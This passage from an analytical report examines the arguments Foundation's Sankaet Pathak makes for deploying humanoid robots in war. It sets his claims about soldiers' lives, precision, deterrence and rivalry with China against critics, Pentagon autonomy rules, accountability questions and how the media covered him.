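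The robot Pathak described to NewsNation belongs in the second row, so it would not need review by senior officials. His rule is stricter than the directive, which allows weapons that choose their own targets if senior officials approve them. But the directive wouldn't require him to keep his rule if he changed his mind.

The Department of Defense directive has no specific provision for a lost radio link, but it lists jamming and poor communications among the causes of failure that designers must guard against. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its operator intended, it must break off or get more instructions. A robot without a link can't get instructions, so it would have to break off. The directive is less clear about a robot that loses contact while it is still within those limits.

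It also doesn't cover unarmed machines, which leaves out the carrying and inspection work that Phantom is meant to do first. It applies only to the Department of Defense, so it wouldn't govern robots that the Department of Homeland Security used on the border.

These rules may soon change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. One aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text could be found as of early December.

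## Why does he say robots should fight, and how has he been challenged?

Pathak gives four reasons for sending humanoids to war: they would take over the jobs most likely to kill soldiers; they could target one person where an air strike would destroy a whole building; a large enough force of them would deter enemies; and China and Russia are pursuing the technology anyway. He gave Koetsier all four within a few minutes in November 2025 and has repeated most of them since. The first and third don't fit together well, because the first promises to make war less harmful and deterrence depends on war being too harmful to start.

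### Soldiers' lives

Pathak told Koetsier that robots should do tasks that are too boring or too dangerous for people, or that people can't do at all. He thinks even the boring tasks affect safety, because understaffed logistics put soldiers at risk. But his main concern is the soldier who would otherwise go in first. He told NewsNation that within ten years humanoids would enter active battlefields first, and soldiers would follow only if necessary.

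Searching buildings for enemy fighters is dangerous for troops. The anonymous roboticist who told WIRED that such robots were nearly feasible gave the example of Fallujah, an Iraqi city where several thousand insurgents hid among 10,000 buildings and US troops went from door to door. *March of the Machines*, a TIME feature (Campbell, 2026), reported that in March 2026 Foundation was about to begin tests with a Marine Corps course on forced entry. Phantoms would learn to place explosives on doors so that troops could break in more safely, a job in which a robot could save lives without carrying a gun.

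Campbell also quotes Mike LeBlanc, a 14-year Marine veteran who was then still at Foundation. LeBlanc saw "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers" and wanted Phantom to use any weapon a person can. A month later, Business Insider's *This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers* attributed the words "moral imperative" to Pathak too, but he was comparing the front lines with people's kitchens. He said humanoids belonged on the front lines, and that home robots had struck him as "kind of stupid" because people can make their own coffee. While LeBlanc's claim is about who should fight, Pathak's is mostly about what a robot company should work on, and a company could act on it by building unarmed robots that carry supplies.

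Jennifer Kavanagh, director of military analysis at the Washington think tank Defense Priorities, raised the main objection to the argument about soldiers' lives. "The human cost of war sometimes keeps us out of war," she told TIME in a feature that the Ugandan magazine The Independent reprinted (*Rise of the AI soldiers*, 2026). A government whose own soldiers won't die may start wars it would otherwise avoid. Robots could then save soldiers in each battle and still lead to more deaths overall, mostly among the enemy and civilians. Nobody in the article estimates how large this effect would be.

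No direct reply from Pathak has turned up. The closest is from July 2026, when he told WIRED, "I wish I could end wars, but I don't think I can." He said he could help make war more precise and reduce collateral damage. This assumes that the number of wars stays the same whatever he builds, which Kavanagh disputes. His remark also contradicts his claim to Koetsier eight months earlier that robots could end many wars before they start.

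Another objection is that a robot doesn't need legs to take a soldier's place. The Next Web points out that the ground robots armies use have wheels, tracks or four legs, and that they succeed because they are simple, cheap and expendable. In January 2026, three Russian soldiers surrendered to an armed Ukrainian ground robot that resembled a small tank. Phantoms fell over more than once while TIME's reporter was visiting Foundation.

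LeBlanc answered that the US military already owns huge numbers of machine guns, grenade launchers and Humvees built for human bodies, which a humanoid could use without modification. A humanoid could also enter low bunkers that drones can't reach. In his interview with Sacra, Pathak argued for legs with an example from the factory, where a wheeled robot carrying a car bumper takes longer to turn. LeBlanc's argument is better for war, but it depends on the robot having good hands. WIRED lists physical manipulation, including picking up a gun, as a major unsolved problem, and Pathak told Business Insider that a reliable, dexterous hand was "the big engineering hurdle".

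### Precision

Pathak calls the military's current robots "a very crude instrument" because most of them fly. He told Koetsier that if a wanted person is inside a building and commanders won't risk soldiers, their only option is to take down the building. He said a humanoid could go in and deal with that one person, so fewer innocent people would die. He drew the same contrast to Business Insider, between "brute force" and "surgical" operations such as extracting a target, which he expected humanoids to manage within five to ten years.

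But commanders already have other options. The Independent describes drones in Ukraine that recognise a specific target and fly through a window to kill one person, without having to climb stairs or open doors. A humanoid would have a clearer advantage in searching rooms or taking someone alive, so extraction is Pathak's best example, though it is also one of the hardest jobs he could have chosen.

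The argument also depends on the robot being able to tell who is a threat. WIRED reports that perception and navigation are still key problems for humanoids in unfamiliar places. The TIME feature gives the example of a child running towards a robot with open scissors, whom a soldier would immediately recognise as harmless. A humanoid could also hurt someone by falling, as Phantom MK-1 weighs as much as a grown man. Prahlad Vadakkepat of the National University of Singapore said that a person who falls next to a baby knows how to land without hurting it, and wondered whether a humanoid would.

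Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, objected that nobody can explain how large language models reach their decisions, and that lethal autonomous systems can't be allowed to "hallucinate" now and then. Pathak's rule that a person chooses the target partly addresses this, but the operator would still depend on what the robot's cameras and software showed. The Next Web reported in spring 2026 that no humanoid had ever fired a weapon in a conflict, so there is no combat record to support the claim of precision.

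LeBlanc's claim that robots would show more restraint than soldiers is more convincing. A frightened soldier may shoot early because waiting could be fatal. A robot could wait until someone aimed at it, and the worst outcome would be a broken machine. But an army would have to order its robots to wait despite that risk, and Pathak has not proposed such a rule.

Precision would also matter little in Foundation's first deployments. Semafor reported that the company planned to use its robots on front lines where civilians are out of reach. That is a sensible place to try an unproven machine, but success there would be little evidence that it could spare civilians elsewhere.

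### Deterrence

Koetsier asked Pathak how humanoids would affect the balance of power, and suggested that China would win any future war if it could build more of them than the United States. Pathak said the result might instead be "mutually assured destruction", the idea that two nuclear powers won't attack each other because neither would survive. In his view, nuclear weapons had "toned down the kind of force we fight with". He said that if the US military could show it had 100,000 working robots, it would end a lot of wars before they start.

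He was conflating a standoff between robot armies of similar strength, which LeBlanc also described to TIME, with American superiority that makes everyone else back down.

The standoff is not much like nuclear deterrence, which works because a war would kill millions of people on both sides. A war between robot armies would mainly destroy machines. LeBlanc said that such a battle "becomes an economic conflict", and he thought this was all for the better. He may be right, but governments would have much less reason to fear such a war. Collin Otis, co-founder of Scout AI, which builds AI for weapons, told TIME that the side whose machines lost would surrender, because sending people against robots would be catastrophic. That prospect would discourage only a country that expected to lose.

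Civilians might also bear more of the harm. LeBlanc argued that attacks on morale, such as Russia's strikes on Ukraine's energy supply, are preferable to firebombing people. He thought they would be the only kind of attack left once humans were off the battlefield. According to the feature, those strikes have left Ukrainians without heat and can count as war crimes.

American superiority would be hard to keep. At about $150,000 each, 100,000 Phantoms would cost $15 billion, which China could afford as easily as the United States. Pathak told TIME that a robot would probably cost less than $20,000 once production reached half a million. The same force would then cost less than $2 billion, which many smaller countries could afford.

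Ukraine offers some evidence against both ideas. It launches up to 9,000 drones a day, and LeBlanc called what he saw there "a complete robot war". Most of those drones arrived after the war began, so they could not have prevented it, but they haven't made either side stop fighting, and the war is now in its fifth year.

TechCentral.ie's *US army eyes rollout of robots with human-like capabilities* (2025) reports Pathak's figure of 100,000 robots but also cites unnamed experts who warn that such robots could make military action more likely by making it seem less risky. The TIME feature describes how this might happen around Taiwan. The US might hesitate to send a crewed ship through a Chinese blockade but feel free to send an unmanned submarine, and China might feel free to sink it. Each step would seem less serious than an attack on a crew, but together they could lead to a full war.

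Pathak acknowledged part of the problem when he told Koetsier that nuclear powers fight proxy wars instead of fighting each other, but he put off giving his opinions on those wars. Proxy wars are a serious gap in his argument because a government would find expendable robots most useful there.

### China and Russia

Pathak told TIME that an arms race in humanoid soldiers is "already happening". He told Business Insider that the Chinese aren't agonising over military humanoids the way Americans are, and that Western countries should be on their guard. He argued that even a utopia has to be defended.

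China and Russia are building military robots, but few of the known ones are humanoids. The Next Web reports that China has demonstrated a military humanoid that copies a person's movements, and that a Chinese company backed by the state arms maker NORINCO raised about $69 million for four-legged robots. Russia is deploying a mortar system that loads and fires without human input. Neither country had sent humanoids into combat by spring 2026, and the news channel France 24 found that viral videos of a Chinese humanoid army were AI-generated.

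China's civilian humanoids are improving quickly. *China is exploring humanoid robots for war* (Walia, 2026) describes one that ran 100 metres in under nine seconds at a competition in Beijing, faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Running on a track doesn't show that a robot could cope with rubble or gunfire, but China would have a strong base to build on if it decided to arm such machines. Pathak told NewsNation that the US was level with China in research but behind in manufacturing. If he is right, the US might lose a race to build the most robots.

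He doesn't always talk about the race as a threat. "World war is bad," he told TIME, but he called a cold war "genuinely a good thing" because it forces everybody to innovate quickly. He wanted China, America and everybody else to have humanoid robots. If he welcomes that outcome, it is unclear why the US should be on alert about it. A company that sells military robots also stands to gain from an arms race, whoever is ahead.

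Pathak also argues that the US needs cheaper tools, telling Koetsier that in wars like Ukraine's "we are spending $100,000 for every $1,000 they're spending". Koetsier took this to mean expensive missiles that shoot down cheap drones. Phantom could make the imbalance worse, since a $1,000 drone that destroyed a $150,000 humanoid would put the ratio at 150 to 1. At the $20,000 price Pathak hopes for, it would still be 20 to 1.

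Kavanagh worries that the race will push people out of the decision to kill. "It's a slippery slope," Kavanagh told TIME, because automation is so appealing and neither side can see what the other is doing. Some Ukrainian drones already attack without a person's approval when jamming cuts their radio link. If China let its robots choose their own targets, American commanders would face pressure to do the same. Pathak's argument from rivalry would then support dropping his own rule that machines decide how to move but not what to shoot.

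### Who is responsible for a wrongful killing?

If a humanoid kills a civilian by mistake, it is unclear whether the commander or the programmer is to blame. According to the TIME feature, international law isn't ready for the question. Bonnie Docherty of Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic said the legal, ethical and accountability concerns "outweigh any potential benefits". Peter Asaro, a philosopher who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, objected that the machines "are not moral or legal agents" and will never understand the ethics of what they do.

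Pathak's closest answer to the question of who is responsible is that it will be the person who approves the shot. He told Business Insider that to fire a gun "you need a human to really sign off", as happens with drones. This identifies who is at fault if an operator knowingly picks the wrong person. It is less clear who is at fault if the software marks a bystander as armed and the operator reasonably trusts it, or if an enemy hacks the robot.

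He also allows exceptions. He said there is no simple line around autonomy, and that an anti-drone gun or Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system, can't wait for a human to react because people would certainly die. Those weapons shoot at objects, so a mistake is less likely to kill someone. But his reasoning about delay could also cover a Phantom that is escorting soldiers when a gunman appears a few metres away. It wouldn't cover a Phantom that went in alone, since only the machine would be at risk. Pathak hasn't said where the exceptions end.

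International rules won't settle this question soon. United Nations talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons because Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026), but they must decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States can still block binding rules.

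### The companies that refuse

Some of Foundation's competitors have decided not to build robots for war. Figure made "a clear policy choice" to avoid military and defense work, according to Sacra's *Foundation's Dual-Use Humanoid Strategy*. That rules out even the unarmed maintenance and logistics jobs that Pathak described to Sacra in early 2025. But Figure has a link to the weapons business through Colby Adcock, its founder's brother, who sits on its board and runs Scout AI. In February 2026, Scout AI tested a group of AI agents that found and attacked a vehicle without further human help.

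Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers took a narrower position in October 2022, in an open letter against arming general-purpose robots, which customers can use for many kinds of work. According to Fortune, they promised not to weaponize their technology to "threaten, harm, or intimidate". The promise is voluntary, applies only to the companies that signed, and still allows them to sell unarmed robots to an army.

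NewsNation mentioned such pledges in October 2025 without reporting that anyone had withdrawn. No later withdrawal has turned up, nor has any independent check on whether all six have kept their word. The Pentagon added one of the six, the Chinese company Unitree, to its list of Chinese military companies in February 2026. The listing shows that the Pentagon doesn't treat Unitree as purely civilian, but it doesn't prove that the company armed a robot.

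Pathak told Business Insider that "courage comes in limited supply", apparently to explain why so few companies have joined him. But a company that turns down defense work gives up money, so fear is not the only possible reason.

### How interviewers handled the ethics

Asplund treated defense as a market that set Foundation apart from Figure, and didn't ask whether robots should kill. Koetsier got much further. When he made a remark about pulling triggers, Pathak admitted that some robots eventually would. Koetsier didn't press the point, and when Pathak made his claim about 100,000 robots, Koetsier compared it to Theodore Roosevelt's "big stick" and ended the interview.

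Television coverage was easier on him. NewsNation reported Pathak's assurances about human control but quoted no critic. On Fox Business, Eric Trump called the technology "a very beautiful thing", and accounts of the interview mention no question about ethics. NDTV did raise the militarisation of humanoids, but its summary gives only Pathak's reply that robots can go where soldiers would be in danger. That reply doesn't address what happens to the people the robots are used against.

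Business Insider got more detail than any of these, including the exceptions to human approval and Pathak's admission that he didn't want to "overstate" the Ukraine test. WIRED asked him about the fear of killer robots, and he called doomsday scenarios "very, very overblown for humanoids". It also asked for details of the contracts. Foundation described two inherited from Boardwalk and three obtained through IHMC, and WIRED concluded that the company had apparently won no new government money on its own.

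TIME gave the ethics the most space and was the only outlet to include several named critics as well as the founders. But its feature has no direct reply from Pathak or LeBlanc to Kavanagh, Docherty or Asaro.
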